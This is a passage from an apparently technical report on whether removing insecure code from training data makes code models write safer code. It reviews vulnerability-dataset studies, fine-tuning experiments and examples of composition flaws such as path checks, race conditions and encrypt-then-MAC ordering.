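The `%` sign gives the remainder of a division. With 12 numbers and 3 parts, the remainder is 0, so the function reaches the last line and returns 4. With 12 numbers and 5 parts, the remainder is 2, and the function stops with an error message, as its programmer intended. With 12 numbers and 0 parts, calculating the remainder requires dividing by zero, so the original program crashes on the line that was supposed to reject bad values.

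Whether this is a vulnerability depends on where `num_splits` comes from. Here are two ways a program might call the function:

```python
slice_size(width, 2)                    # never zero
slice_size(width, model["num_splits"])  # whatever the model file contains
```

A program that makes only the first call is safe, but the second call is dangerous if the program opens model files from strangers. In TensorFlow, for example, an attacker could make a model file in which the number of parts was zero, according to NVD's *CVE-2021-29599 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. TensorFlow's developers fixed the problem in the next release and in four older versions, according to their advisory on the CIRCL vulnerability site.

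The function has a precondition: `num_splits` must not be zero. Other preconditions concern shared variables or earlier steps, such as whether the user has logged in. In the notation of the computer scientist Tony Hoare, programmers write

{P} *f* {Q}

to mean that if the precondition P holds when the function *f* starts, then Q holds when it finishes. Here P is "`num_splits` is not zero" and Q is "the result is the size of each part". A program that contains *f* avoids the flaw if P holds at every call it can actually make. The text of *f* is enough to work out P, at least in a simple case like this one, but only the rest of the program shows whether P holds.

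Researchers who build static analysers make a related distinction between manifest and latent bugs, which Risse and colleagues take from a 2022 paper by Le and others. A manifest bug causes a failure regardless of how the rest of the program uses the function. For example, if the first line of `slice_size` set `num_splits` to zero, every call would fail. A latent bug causes a failure only if a caller breaks a precondition. The real `slice_size` has a latent bug, which became a vulnerability because TensorFlow passed the function a number that an outsider could choose. A flaw like this is context-dependent, meaning nobody can tell whether it exists without seeing the code around the function.

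### How many functions need context

Risse and colleagues studied how common such flaws are in BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, three datasets that researchers use to train and test vulnerability detectors. The datasets consist mainly of C functions from open-source projects, each labelled "vulnerable" or "secure". The team randomly selected 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset. These 300 functions came from 80 projects.

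Two security researchers on the team then judged every function independently, which took more than 150 hours. They read the fix and any CVE record, and decided whether the function had been the source of the vulnerability. If so, they decided whether someone could identify the vulnerability from the function alone. They agreed on the first judgement for 82% of the functions and on the second for 98%, and settled the rest by discussion.

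Only 151 of the 300 functions turned out to be vulnerable. The dataset makers had labeled every function that a security fix changed as vulnerable, but a fix often changes functions that aren't. For example, a programmer who repairs one function may have to pass it an extra value, which means editing every function that calls it.

All 151 vulnerable functions were context-dependent. In about half, the flaw depended on the behaviour of a function that the code called, such as what values it could return. In most of the others, it depended on the values callers passed in, as in the TensorFlow example. A few depended on shared variables, type definitions or the computer's configuration.

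The team also drew 30 functions labelled secure from each dataset and tried to think of a reasonable program in which each one would cause a vulnerability. They succeeded for 82 of the 90. Across both samples, the function's text alone was not enough to tell whether it was secure for 233 of 241 functions, or 97%. The paper describes this as "more than 90%".

The exact figures may not apply to other code. Many C functions receive the memory address of some data and crash if that address is empty, so it is often easy to invent a caller that crashes them. Python handles memory automatically and has fewer flaws of this type. In any language, some weaknesses, such as a password written into the source code, are visible in a single function. The sample may also contain few manifest bugs because these fail in every test, so programmers tend to notice them before release.

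A July 2026 study found a lower figure. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 each of 138 functions with real vulnerabilities, along with a summary of the confirmed flaw, and asked whether the function's text was enough to reach the right verdict. The model answered that outside evidence was necessary for 99 of the 138 (72%). In 60% of those 99 cases, the evidence was inside a function that the code called. In 19% it was in the checks made by callers, and in the rest it was in earlier steps of the data's path or in definitions elsewhere.

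One of these functions comes from PJSIP, a library for internet calls. It reads the next character of a message without checking whether the message has ended. That looks like ordinary text processing, and it is harmless as long as the caller stops in time. In CVE-2022-21723, a malformed message made the caller move past the end, so the function read memory outside the message.

The gap between 72% and 100% may come from the method. Claude knew what the flaw was, which makes it easier to see in a function. The human reviewers also knew about the fix, but they may have been stricter about what a function's text can establish. Either way, a filter looking at single functions could not reliably identify most of the real vulnerabilities in these samples.

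### What a clean scan establishes

A developer who filters functions one at a time must either discard safe code or keep code that would be dangerous elsewhere. The database query that takes its table name from a fixed list is one example. Discarding every function with a precondition would remove most ordinary code, including 82 of the 90 functions in the "secure" sample.

Even a perfect analyser of single functions could usually show only that a function is safe if its callers meet certain conditions. Real filters show less, because a scan without alerts doesn't identify those conditions. The function then goes into the training set as safe code, possibly without the caller that made it safe.

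Training a classifier to recognise insecure functions does not avoid the problem, because the classifier needs labelled examples, and Risse and colleagues found that about half of the "vulnerable" labels they checked were wrong. High test scores are not much reassurance either. They trained a simple model only on how often each word occurs in a function. On BigVul it scored 0.86 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.96 for the best published detector. It scored 0.62 against 0.68 on Devign, but only 0.11 against 0.48 on DiverseVul. A classifier can therefore do well on some popular tests by learning which words tend to appear in vulnerable files, and a filter built that way might remove code because of its vocabulary.

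### Recovering the missing context

Instead of judging each function alone, a developer could analyse whole projects before cutting them up for training, since projects on GitHub are mostly complete. An analyser that follows calls between functions could detect that every caller of `slice_size` passes a 2. Some tools already do this. According to Semgrep's documentation, the free Community Edition analyses only one function at a time, while the commercial Semgrep Code follows data across functions and, if the user chooses, across files. The wider analysis takes longer, which matters for a collection of hundreds of millions of files.

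Language models can use the surrounding code too, but simply adding it to the input does not help. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on PrimeVul, a more carefully labelled dataset. UniXcoder, a small code model, classified 56.7% of functions correctly when given only the function, and 54.2% when also given the surrounding code. Guessing would give about 50%. The team then had a language model summarise the callers, called functions and shared variables, select the most relevant, and learn to reason about them step by step. Accuracy rose to 67.8%.

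The detector in *Graph Is the Verifier* can look up callers and data flows in the project as it needs them. In a test on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its fixed version, it judged both correctly in 38% of pairs, compared with 27% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 25% for random guessing. Context helps, but these detectors are still far too unreliable to certify a training set.

A different approach is to state the conditions that make code unsafe instead of labeling it safe or unsafe. Liu and Böhme's tool CREED has a language model list the assumptions a programmer seems to have made in a function and when each would fail. For `slice_size`, the ideal output would be "unsafe if `num_splits` can be zero". CREED correctly explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities. The researchers also checked the first finding for each function by hand, and 37 of the 50 were real. In 10 of the 13 false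 alarms, CREED had identified the condition correctly, but a caller or a separate check in the program already prevented it.

So CREED often identified what a function needed but misjudged whether the program provided it. Analyzing the whole project could settle that question in some cases. A developer could also keep the stated conditions beside the functions in the training data, so that a model would learn each function together with its precondition. This would take a lot of checking, since CREED produced 310 findings for the 50 functions, about six each.

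Libraries are harder to check because many of their callers are in other people's programs. A project-wide analysis can list what a library's public functions require, but it can't check whether every caller meets those requirements. Training code has the same problem, even if it came from a complete application. The analysis can show that `slice_size` was safe in its original project, but the model will write similar functions into new programs, whose callers didn't exist when the training code was filtered.

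## Does removing insecure code from the training data help?

A filter that misses many flaws could still be useful if it removes enough others. Very few researchers have tested this by training the same model twice, once on a full collection of code and once on the same collection without the flagged code, and comparing what the two versions write. In the largest such experiment, cleaning the data cut the share of flagged functions by almost two-thirds, but it cut the number of security issues by less than half.

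### Two versions of one model

For *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), Improta, Tufano and colleagues extracted functions with written descriptions from about 24 million Python files in The Stack. They discarded tests, placeholders, very long functions and descriptions of fewer than ten words, which left about 5.5 million function-description pairs. They used 4,413,130 of these for training and kept 551,641 for the final test.

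They then scanned the training functions with Semgrep, using 686 rules. It flagged 219,723 functions (4.98%) and found syntax errors in another 37,253. More than half of the issues were poor coding practices, such as opening a file without stating its text encoding or sending a web request without a time limit. About a fifth of the flagged functions had a security issue, or about 44,000 functions (1% of the training set). The most common security issue was CWE-502, in which a program rebuilds stored objects from data that an outsider may have tampered with. SQL injection and weak cryptographic algorithms were also in the top five.

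The researchers fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, one on the full training set and the other on the 4,156,154 functions that remained after they removed everything flagged or broken. Each copy then wrote all 551,641 test functions from their descriptions and first lines, and Semgrep scanned the results.

Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions written by the copy of the model trained on the full set and 2.16% of those written by the copy trained with insecure code removed. When it flagged only one of the two versions of a function, the flagged version was about six times as likely to come from the copy trained on the full set.

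Cleaning the training data did not clearly make the model's code less correct. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems with tests, the two copies solved 51% and 50%, a difference of one or two problems. A test that small could miss a loss of several points, but a larger comparison also found little difference: both copies reproduced the original programmer's function exactly about 11% of the time. The copy trained on cleaned data also made slightly fewer syntax errors. The cleaning removed only 6% of the functions, so the model still had plenty of code to learn from.

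In one test, the description called for a column of hashes, short codes computed from each vehicle's listing number. The first copy used MD5, an old algorithm that lets people construct two inputs with the same hash. The second used SHA-256, which Semgrep recommends in place of MD5. A filter should produce this kind of change, but it may not have made any program safer. MD5 is dangerous where the hash protects something, such as a digital signature, but its weakness may not matter if a program only uses the hash to label rows in a table of cars.

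### How many security issues remained

Improta and colleagues give the total number of issues in each copy's output and the percentage in each category, but not the number of security issues. The category counts in this table are therefore calculated from those totals and percentages. For example, 6.87% of 73,251 issues is about 5,030.

| Type of issue in the output | Full training set | Cleaned training set | Change |
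|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | about 47,900 | about 13,800 | −71% |
| Good practice | about 18,400 | about 4,600 | −75% |
| Security | about 5,030 | about 2,760 | −45% |
| Correctness | about 1,880 | about 1,280 | −32% |
| All issues | 73,251 | 22,466 | −69% |

The headline result overstates the gain in security because most of the issues that disappeared were untidy code, such as `if` statements whose branches do the same thing. Security issues fell from about one in every 110 functions to one in every 200. Both rates are far below those in the security benchmarks, because these were ordinary functions.

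A 45% fall is a real improvement for an automatic filter. The cleaned fine-tuning data contained no functions that Semgrep had flagged, yet the same rules still found about 2,760 issues in the model's output. Flaws that Semgrep missed in the fine-tuning data can't easily explain these, because its rules detected them in the output. The model had probably either learned them in pretraining or produced them without learning them from examples.

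By the same calculation, the original model, which had only been pretrained, produced about 5,150 security issues, almost as many as the copy fine-tuned on the full set. So fine-tuning on ordinary code barely changed the number, while fine-tuning on cleaned code nearly halved it. The comparison is rough because 15% of the original model's functions had syntax errors, about twice the rate of either copy.

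### What this experiment can't settle

DeepSeek-Coder was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code, before the experiment. Improta and colleagues had no access to that data and filtered only the fine-tuning data. They found that fine-tuning on clean code can improve a model that has already seen a lot of unfiltered code. They did not test a model that had never seen insecure code. Cleaning the pretraining data as well might have had a larger effect.

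The researchers also removed about 176,000 functions flagged for other reasons, and those with syntax errors, at the same time as the roughly 44,000 with security issues. Some of the security gain may therefore have come from training on tidier code in general. A third copy of the model, trained on everything except the 44,000 functions with security issues, would have separated the two effects.

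A more serious problem is that Semgrep both filtered the training data and checked the output. A model trained on code without Semgrep alerts learns to write code without Semgrep alerts, which is not necessarily secure. If the model replaced a flaw that Semgrep detects with one that it doesn't, the number of alerts would fall but the program would be no safer.

The researchers checked 400 randomly chosen flags by hand and judged 97.75% of them correct, whereas about half of Semgrep's flags in Firouzi and Ghafari's study were false. The difference probably arises because most of the flags here concerned simple problems, such as a missing time limit, that a reader can confirm from the line itself. The check did not cover flaws that Semgrep missed.

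There is evidence that this kind of circular testing inflates results. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code and re-tested 66 of the methods on Google's Gemma 4 31B. The security methods reduced the number of detector alerts far more often than they raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

Kadam also compared a smaller group of methods with simply having the model write several answers and keeping the one that ranks best, partly on an analyser's results. With the same amount of computation, the training methods clearly beat this alternative only on the issue counts of their own analysers. Not all of these methods are forms of safe-only training, so the result doesn't show that the gain from Semgrep filtering is illusory. But someone should repeat the experiment with exploit tests, or at least a different analyser,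 before relying on the 45%.

The experiment also covers only one small model and one language.

### A smaller experiment with Bandit

Xia and Alalfi tested safe-only training on a much smaller scale. They took a quarter of the Python functions in CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions with descriptions, and scanned them with Bandit. It flagged 6,965 of the 113,811 functions, or about 6%, though they had expected 10% to 15%. They trained CodeT5, an older, already pretrained code model, on all 113,811 functions and separately on the 106,846 that Bandit hadn't flagged.

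They then gave both versions five requests that each invite a well-known mistake: encrypt some text, check whether a user exists in a database, run a system command, evaluate an expression, and load stored data from a file. They made each request three times, but each version gave the same answer every time, leaving only five pairs to compare.

Most of the answers were unusable. For the encryption request, both versions repeated the same few input checks more than 40 times and never encrypted anything. Neither wrote a function that ran a command or evaluated an expression. For the stored data, both chose JSON, which is safe to load, so those answers showed no difference either.

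The two versions differed only on the database request. The version trained on the full set put the user's name directly into the query, and Bandit flagged a possible SQL injection. The version trained on filtered data used parameters, but it repeated the same condition many times, and the query needed repairs before it could run. Xia and Alalfi rated this code secure, which is fair for the query, but the function is unusable. Even with the repairs they suggest, it would report that every user exists, because it returns "true" without reading the database's reply.

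Xia and Alalfi call their evidence "weak but supporting". Only one pair was informative, so the difference could easily be chance. They also found that filtering did not make the code less correct, but both versions were wrong so often that correctness had little room to fall. Xia and Alalfi list several reasons for the poor output, including short training, input cut off at 1,024 characters, and requests much briefer than the descriptions in the training data.

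### Fine-tuning on a small set of vetted programs

Developers can also build a small dataset and vet every program in it, instead of removing insecure code from a large one. Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, as part of their work on CoV-Eval, a benchmark for code security. They used GPT-4o to create programming tasks in which a flaw is likely, and had the tasks completed automatically. They kept only the programs that VC-Judge, a language model they had trained to recognise vulnerabilities, labelled as not vulnerable. This left 1,200 programs, which they turned into 2,400 training examples.

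They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a general-purpose model from Meta, on these examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on CodeAlpaca, a public set of 20,000 coding examples that had not gone through a security review. They examined 2,000 of its examples by hand and found vulnerabilities in 4.4%.

The table shows the results as percentages. The two completion columns and CyberSecEval, a benchmark from another team, measure how often the model's code was secure. The repair column shows the share of vulnerable programs that the model fixed, and HumanEval measures whether code works.

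| Fine-tuning data | CoV-Eval, 54 original tasks | CoV-Eval, 270 newer tasks | CoV-Eval, repair | CyberSecEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 58.9 | 43.0 | 23.4 | 14.5 |
| Vetted programs | 63.0 | 76.3 | 24.5 | 26.3 | 16.0 |
| CodeAlpaca | 40.7 | 49.6 | 6.1 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CodeAlpaca, then vetted programs | 53.7 | 74.8 | 11.7 | 29.7 | 18.8 |

Training on the vetted programs made generated code much more secure on CoV-Eval's completion tasks, while training on CodeAlpaca made it less secure. Mou and colleagues conclude that secure training data makes a model's code more secure, and that training on code without a rigorous security review may make it less secure.

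The vetted programs also raised the score on CyberSecEval, an outside benchmark, but only by about 3 points, while the unvetted CodeAlpaca data raised it by almost 6. The results on the two benchmarks probably differ because CoV-Eval is so similar to the vetted training data. The same method produced the new tasks in both, and VC-Judge both selected the training programs and graded the CoV-Eval completions. VC-Judge agreed with human reviewers on only about three-quarters of the completions they checked, so a model could gain points by learning VC-Judge's mistakes.

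The two training sets differ in size, source and type of task as well as in vetting. To isolate the effect of vetting, Mou and colleagues would have needed a third model trained on all their new programs, including the vulnerable ones that VC-Judge removed.

Fine-tuning on the vetted programs made the model worse at repairing vulnerable code, lowering its repair rate from 43% to 25%. Most of this drop probably came from narrow fine-tuning on writing code, rather than from a lack of flawed code to practice fixing, because CodeAlpaca, which does contain some insecure code, lowered the repair rate much further.

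Results with newer models are more encouraging. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* covers five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and ten partly written programs in four languages. Further training on secure examples removed more weaknesses than any of three ways of rewording the request, but no strategy worked consistently across models and tasks. All of them eliminated SQL injection. Input checks and limits on how often a user can make requests were much harder to get right, because the code they need depends on the program. Some fixes also introduced new weaknesses, often in the input checks that the model had just added. These results also depend on a static analyser, CodeQL, which was used to check the output.

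### How clean the data has to be

If every remaining flaw in the training data did noticeable harm, an imperfect filter would be a poor investment. One experiment suggests that the last few flaws matter little. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* describes a form of preference training, so it is not strict safe-only training, but its developers varied how many of the training items were faulty. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) reports these results for the code model StarCoder2:

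| Training items with errors | Insecure output | Working code |
|---|---|---|
| 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| 12.7%, after one round of corrections | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| 9.4%, after three rounds | 12.2% | 36.5% |
| 0%, after deleting the remaining faulty items | 11.7% | 37.9% |

The first round of corrections to the training examples cut the model's insecure output by almost two-thirds. Deleting the examples that were still insecure did not improve security further, and it slightly reduced the share of code that worked. More rounds of correction didn't help either, partly because they tended to make the examples needlessly complicated.

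This supports the weak form of the proposal, since a developer may get most of the benefit without a perfect filter. It also counts against the strong form, because more than a tenth of the output was still insecure even with no detected errors left in the fine-tuning data. As with DeepSeek-Coder, though, the model had already been pretrained, and some errors may have gone undetected.

### Filtering the pretraining data

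To test the strong form, developers would have to filter the code used in pretraining. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* recommends removing known vulnerabilities and dangerous patterns at that stage. *aiXcoder-7B* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar attempt with a 7-billion-parameter code model. Before pretraining, its developers deleted files that would not parse, then ran the static analyser SonarQube on the rest and deleted files with problems such as defects or vulnerabilities. They then trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens of code and other text.

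So filtering is practical at that scale, and a model trained on filtered data can still become good at programming. The finished model solved 54.9% of HumanEval problems, compared with 49.4% for a DeepSeek-Coder model of similar size. But Jiang and colleagues tested only how well it completes code, not how secure that code is. They also did not train a second model on unfiltered data, so even a good security score would have been hard to attribute to filtering, because the model differs from similar models in many other ways, including how its developers grouped related files during training.

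A controlled experiment could test whether removing insecure code from the training data helps. A review of 114 papers by He and colleagues describes a similar experiment on correctness, in which researchers pretrained models with and without code samples that fail to compile. They kept the model's design, the amount of training and the rest of the data the same, and the model trained without the broken samples wrote more correct code. The review's discussion of vulnerable training code includes no equivalent experiment for security. Such an experiment would be harder to set up because no tool can reliably determine whether code is secure, whereas a compiler can check whether it compiles.

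### What the review of 114 papers concludes

Research on adding vulnerable code also suggests that the training data matters, because models write more vulnerable code when their fine-tuning set contains more vulnerable examples. This doesn't show that filtering can undo the harm, and the review found little evidence that it can.

A review by He and colleagues identified ten papers that link vulnerable training code to insecure output, using three kinds of evidence. Some are audits of training data, such as a search for known vulnerabilities in The Stack v2. Others examine only a model's output, such as one that found Copilot repeated programmers' old flaws more often than the later fixes. The rest changed the training data and observed the effect, which is the only direct test of cause. The experiment that the review describes in most detail involved malicious code planted in the training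 data, not the ordinary mistakes that a filter would remove.

The review lists the Semgrep experiment with the studies of incorrect code, not among the ten, and cites it for its small reduction in syntax errors, from 7.13% to 6.68%. More than half of the links between data and output that the review records are about correctness.

He et al. accept that filtering and other changes to training data can improve a model's code in particular settings. But they caution that few studies change one property of a dataset while keeping the model and how people use it the same. They also warn that the number of papers reporting a link reflects how much attention it has received, "not causal strength".

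## How can safe pieces of code make an unsafe program?

A filter checks for dangerous pieces of code, but a vulnerability can also come from how a programmer combines pieces that were each safe in their original programs. Such a composition flaw usually arises when a piece has a precondition that its original program met but the new one does not. MITRE's catalogue lists at least five ways this can happen.

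### Lengths in different units

Computers store text as bytes. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) defines the most widely used text encoding, which stores each character in one to four bytes.

Suppose one function limits usernames to 10 characters, and another copies the username into a buffer (a reserved block of memory) of 10 bytes. The limit works correctly, and the copying is safe if the buffer is at least as long as the text. But a character can take up to 4 bytes, so 10 characters can need 40. A name in unaccented English letters fits, so ordinary tests pass. A 10-character Japanese name usually takes 30 bytes, and in a language such as C the last 20 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Measuring the text in bytes or reserving 40 bytes fixes the problem. In C, the buffer also needs one more byte for the zero that marks the end of the text.

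MITRE's *CWE-135* gives an example with a 53-character sentence in "wide" characters, which take four bytes each on most Linux systems. One wrong version of the code reserves 53 bytes. The correct version adds one character for the end marker and multiplies by the character size, reserving 54 × 4 = 216 bytes.

A programmer can create a flaw by copying a good habit from other code. Many C functions take a size in bytes, but a standard Windows function for converting text takes the size of its input in bytes and the size of its output buffer in characters. In the example in Microsoft's *Unicode and ANSI Buffer Size Mismatches*, the output buffer has room for 256 characters of two bytes each. The programmer gives its size in bytes, 512, so the function may write 512 characters, or 1,024 bytes, into a 512-byte buffer. Microsoft calls this mistake "somewhat common" on Windows.

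A recent case involved Rack, which connects web servers to programs written in Ruby. When Rack sent certain error pages, it gave their length in characters instead of bytes, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34831 Detail*. The word "café" has four characters but takes five bytes, so the stated length of a page containing it would be one byte too short. Ruby manages memory automatically, so the error didn't cause a memory overflow. But the software receiving the page could misidentify where one response ended and the next began. Rack's developers fixed the problem in three versions released by April 2026.

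### Checks in the wrong order

Many programs check a file path before using it, to keep users inside a permitted folder. They also resolve the path, which means converting it to its simplest form. For example, two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so `/users/cwe/../xyz` resolves to `/users/xyz`. MITRE's *CWE-180* describes what happens when a program does these two things in the wrong order. Its example is in Java, but the Python equivalent is:

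```python
# Unsafe: checks the path, then resolves it
if path.startswith("/safe_dir/"):
    return os.path.realpath(path)

# Safe: resolves the path, then checks it
real = os.path.realpath(path)
if real.startswith("/safe_dir/"):
    return real
```

Both versions contain the same check and the same call to `realpath`. The check is reliable only after the program has resolved the path. The first version runs the check before that, so a path can begin with `/safe_dir/` and still use `..` to lead out of that folder.

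The same mistake occurs with other kinds of input. One product in MITRE's list of real cases searched web addresses for dangerous characters before decoding them, so it missed characters written as numeric codes. The general fix, given in OpenSSF's *CWE-180*, part of a secure-coding guide for Python, is to convert text to a standard form before validating it. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice. A programmer might decode and check an address in the right order, then pass it to a library that decodes it again. The second decoding can produce characters that the check would have rejected.

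### Changes between check and use

The corrected version above still leaves a short gap between checking the path and opening the file. If someone changes what the path refers to during that gap, the program opens a file that it did not check. MITRE's *CWE-367* calls this a time-of-check time-of-use race condition.

The main example is a program that runs with an administrator's rights on behalf of ordinary users. Before opening a file, the program checks with the operating system whether the user may write to it. The check is correct, and the program then opens the file. But both steps identify the file by name, and between them someone can make that name refer to a different file. The program then uses its administrator's rights to open a file that the user has no right to change. In a folder that only the program can write to, the same code would be safe.

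The program can fix this by taking on the user's rights before opening the file, so that the operating system checks permission as part of opening it. Another fix is to lock the file before the check and keep it locked until the program has finished. MITRE's most basic advice is to leave out the separate check. That doesn't solve the problem, but it removes a false sense of security.

A similar race can occur in a database. In July 2026, GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed a flaw in a login library called better-auth. The library issues codes that an application exchanges for access, and each code should work only once. When an application submitted a code, the library looked it up and then deleted it, so two simultaneous requests could both find the code before either deleted it. A developer can prevent this by finding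 and deleting the code in a single database operation, so that only one request can succeed.

MITRE notes that races of this sort, which don't involve links between files, are rarely reported but "likely to occur in code that attempts to be secure". This is a problem for anyone selecting training data, because a function with a check looks more careful than one without.

### Text prepared for a different setting

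The right way to neutralise text against cross-site scripting depends on where in the web page the text goes. In this example, the program prepares a caption once and uses it in two places:

```python
text = html.escape(caption, quote=False)   # neutralises <, > and &

"<p>" + text + "</p>"                      # safe
"<img src='boat.jpg' alt='" + text + "'>"  # unsafe
```

An apostrophe is an ordinary character in the paragraph, but in the second line it marks the beginning or end of the image's description. If the caption is "O'Brien's boat", the browser ends the description after "O" and reads the rest as further settings for the image. An attacker could write a caption that adds a setting that runs code.

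MITRE's *CWE-838* has a similar example in PHP. It uses a function that left single quotation marks unchanged by default until PHP 8.1, so the same line of code is safe from that version on.

The fix is to encode text for the part of the page where it will appear. Here, leaving out `quote=False` is enough, because Python's function encodes quotation marks by default. It wouldn't be enough in a part of the page that the browser runs as JavaScript, because HTML encoding doesn't stop text from acting as code there. MITRE recommends template libraries that help choose the right encoding, so the programmer doesn't have to remember which one each part of the page needs.

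### Checks that each part leaves to the other

A program that handles private data needs two different checks. Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorisation establishes what that user may do. MITRE's *CWE-862* gives the example of a message board that does only the first. A simplified version in Python is:

```python
def read_message(message_id):
    return db.execute("SELECT body FROM messages WHERE id = ?",
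                      (message_id,))

user = log_in(name, password)   # stops if the password is wrong
read_message(requested_id)
```

The login works, and the query uses a parameter, so it has no SQL injection flaw. But nothing checks that the message belongs to the user, so anyone with an account can read everyone's messages. Whoever wrote `read_message` and whoever wrote the code that calls it may each have expected the other to check. The flaw in PublicCMS was similar, since a function there checked the site but not the user before cancelling a payment.

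The repair is to include the user in the query:

```python
def read_message(message_id, user):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT body FROM messages WHERE id = ? AND recipient = ?",
        (message_id, user))
```

The original function would have been fine in a program that one person runs on their own computer, but it can become dangerous without any change to its code. MITRE notes that authorisation flaws can appear when developers turn a single-user application into one for many users.

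Assigning permissions by role, such as "administrator" or "customer", may not solve the problem either. Two customers have the same role, so a program that checks only roles would still let one read the other's messages.

### Chains and composites in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE's *Chains and Composites* defines a chain as a sequence of two or more weaknesses in which one directly creates the conditions for the next. The first weakness is "primary" and the one it leads to is "resultant".

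The standard example is CWE-680, in which an integer overflow leads to a buffer overflow. A program calculates how much memory it needs by multiplying the number of items by the size of each. If the result is too large for the variable that stores it, the value starts again from zero. For example, 1,073,741,825 items of 4 bytes each need 4,294,967,300 bytes, but a 32-bit variable would store the result as 4. The program then reserves 4 bytes and copies far more data into them. Checking the number of items before multiplying prevents both overflows.

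A composite consists of two or more weaknesses that create a vulnerability only when they are all present at once. MITRE's example is CWE-61, in which a program follows a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, to somewhere it shouldn't go. The entry has four components:

- The program uses a file name that others can predict.
- The permissions let other users interfere with the file or its folder.
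- There is a gap in time in which they can do so.
- The name can come to refer to a different file.

Removing any one of these is enough to prevent the vulnerability. A programmer could, for instance, choose a random file name.

The catalogue has only four composites and three "named chains", which are chains common enough to have their own numbers. It also lists more than 80 weaknesses that can start a chain.

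The terms "chain" and "composite" only partly fit composition flaws, because the parts of a chain or composite are themselves weaknesses. In the five kinds of composition flaw above, each piece may be safe on its own, so MITRE gives the faulty combination its own entry, such as CWE-180 for checking before resolving. The closest general term is "reliance", which MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines as a security-relevant assumption that something has a certain property. A reliance can lead to a weakness if nothing guarantees that property.

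Chains also help explain why static analysers disagree. One tool may report the faulty multiplication and another the buffer overflow elsewhere in the code, and MITRE points out that both would be right. A filter that checks each function separately might remove one link of a chain and keep the other.

### Secure encryption combined with secure authentication

A clear proof that two secure parts can make an insecure whole comes from cryptography. In *Authenticated Encryption*, Bellare and Namprempre (2000) studied two tools that programs often use together and defined what it means for each to be secure.

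An encryption scheme turns a message into a ciphertext to keep it private. It is secure, in the sense used here, if an attacker cannot tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains, even after seeing encryptions of other messages they chose. A message authentication code, or MAC, protects against forgery. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and the recipient uses the same key to check it. The MAC is secure if an attacker cannot produce a valid tag for a new message, even after seeing tags for messages they chose.

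A programmer who wants both privacy and protection against forgery can combine the two tools in three ways. In the table, M is the message, E(M) is its encryption and T(M) is its tag. The tools use separate keys. The last column comes from lecture slides by the cryptographer Nadia Heninger.

| Order | What the sender transmits | Always private? | Always detects an altered ciphertext? | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
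| Encrypt-and-MAC | E(M) and T(M) | No | No | SSH |
| MAC-then-encrypt | E(M and T(M)) | Yes | No | TLS 1.2 |
| Encrypt-then-MAC | E(M) and T(E(M)) | Yes | Yes | IPsec |

"Yes" means that Bellare and Namprempre proved the property holds for every combination of a secure encryption scheme and a secure MAC. "No" means that they found at least one such combination for which it fails. A product that uses one of the first two orders may still be secure, but the programmer has to show that for the specific encryption scheme and MAC it uses.

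Encrypt-and-MAC can leak information because the tag is sent unencrypted. Say a company sends its broker the word "buy" or "sell" every morning. Good encryption produces a different ciphertext each time, even for the same word, but common MACs such as HMAC always give the same message the same tag. An eavesdropper can therefore see whether today's order matches yesterday's, as Jack Lloyd explains in a message quoted by Gutmann in *general defensive crypto coding principles* (2006).

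A MAC can leak even more and still be secure by definition. Take any secure MAC and make a new one by adding the first letter of the message to the end of the tag:

T′(M) = T(M) followed by the first letter of M

The new MAC is as hard to forge as the old one, because a forger would still have to produce T(M). But anyone who sees the tag learns the first letter of the message. A secure MAC only has to prevent forgery, not keep the message secret, so this one is safe to use in a program that sends its messages unencrypted.

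MAC-then-encrypt removes this leak by encrypting the tag. But an encryption scheme can be secure without protecting the ciphertext from changes. For example, a secure scheme hides the message just as well if it adds a spare bit to the end of every ciphertext, which the recipient ignores when decrypting. An attacker can then flip that bit, and the recipient will accept a ciphertext that the sender never sent. The message is unchanged, but an attacker who can send altered ciphertexts may learn something from how the recipient responds to them.

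Encrypt-then-MAC avoids both problems. The sender computes the tag from the ciphertext, which is already public, so the tag reveals nothing more about the message. The recipient checks the tag first and rejects an altered ciphertext without decrypting it. The proof needs a slightly stronger MAC, one for which an attacker can't make a new valid tag even for a message that already has one.

This result holds only under certain conditions, though many people took it to mean that encrypting first is always right. Common encryption methods use a starting value, called an initialization vector, to make repeated messages look different. The proof covers these methods only if the sender chooses that value at random, sends it as part of the ciphertext and includes it when computing the tag. An international standard, ISO 19772, cited Bellare and Namprempre in support of its encrypt-then-MAC method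 but did not require a random value and left the value out of the tag. Namprempre, Rogaway and Shrimpton wrote in *Reconsidering Generic Composition* that this made the method "trivial to break", and the standards body began revising the standard in response.

Namprempre and colleagues then examined 160 ways to combine a MAC with an encryption method that uses a starting value. Eight were always secure, and two more were secure with weaker guarantees. The researchers could not determine whether two others were secure, and the remaining 148 were insecure or meaningless. The parts were sound in all 160, so the security of the parts does little to determine whether the combination is secure. Some of the secure combinations resemble MAC-then-encrypt, so even the order is not a reliable guide by itself. The researchers generated the combinations systematically, so these counts don't measure how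 often programmers choose a bad one.

### Flaws that a filter can remove

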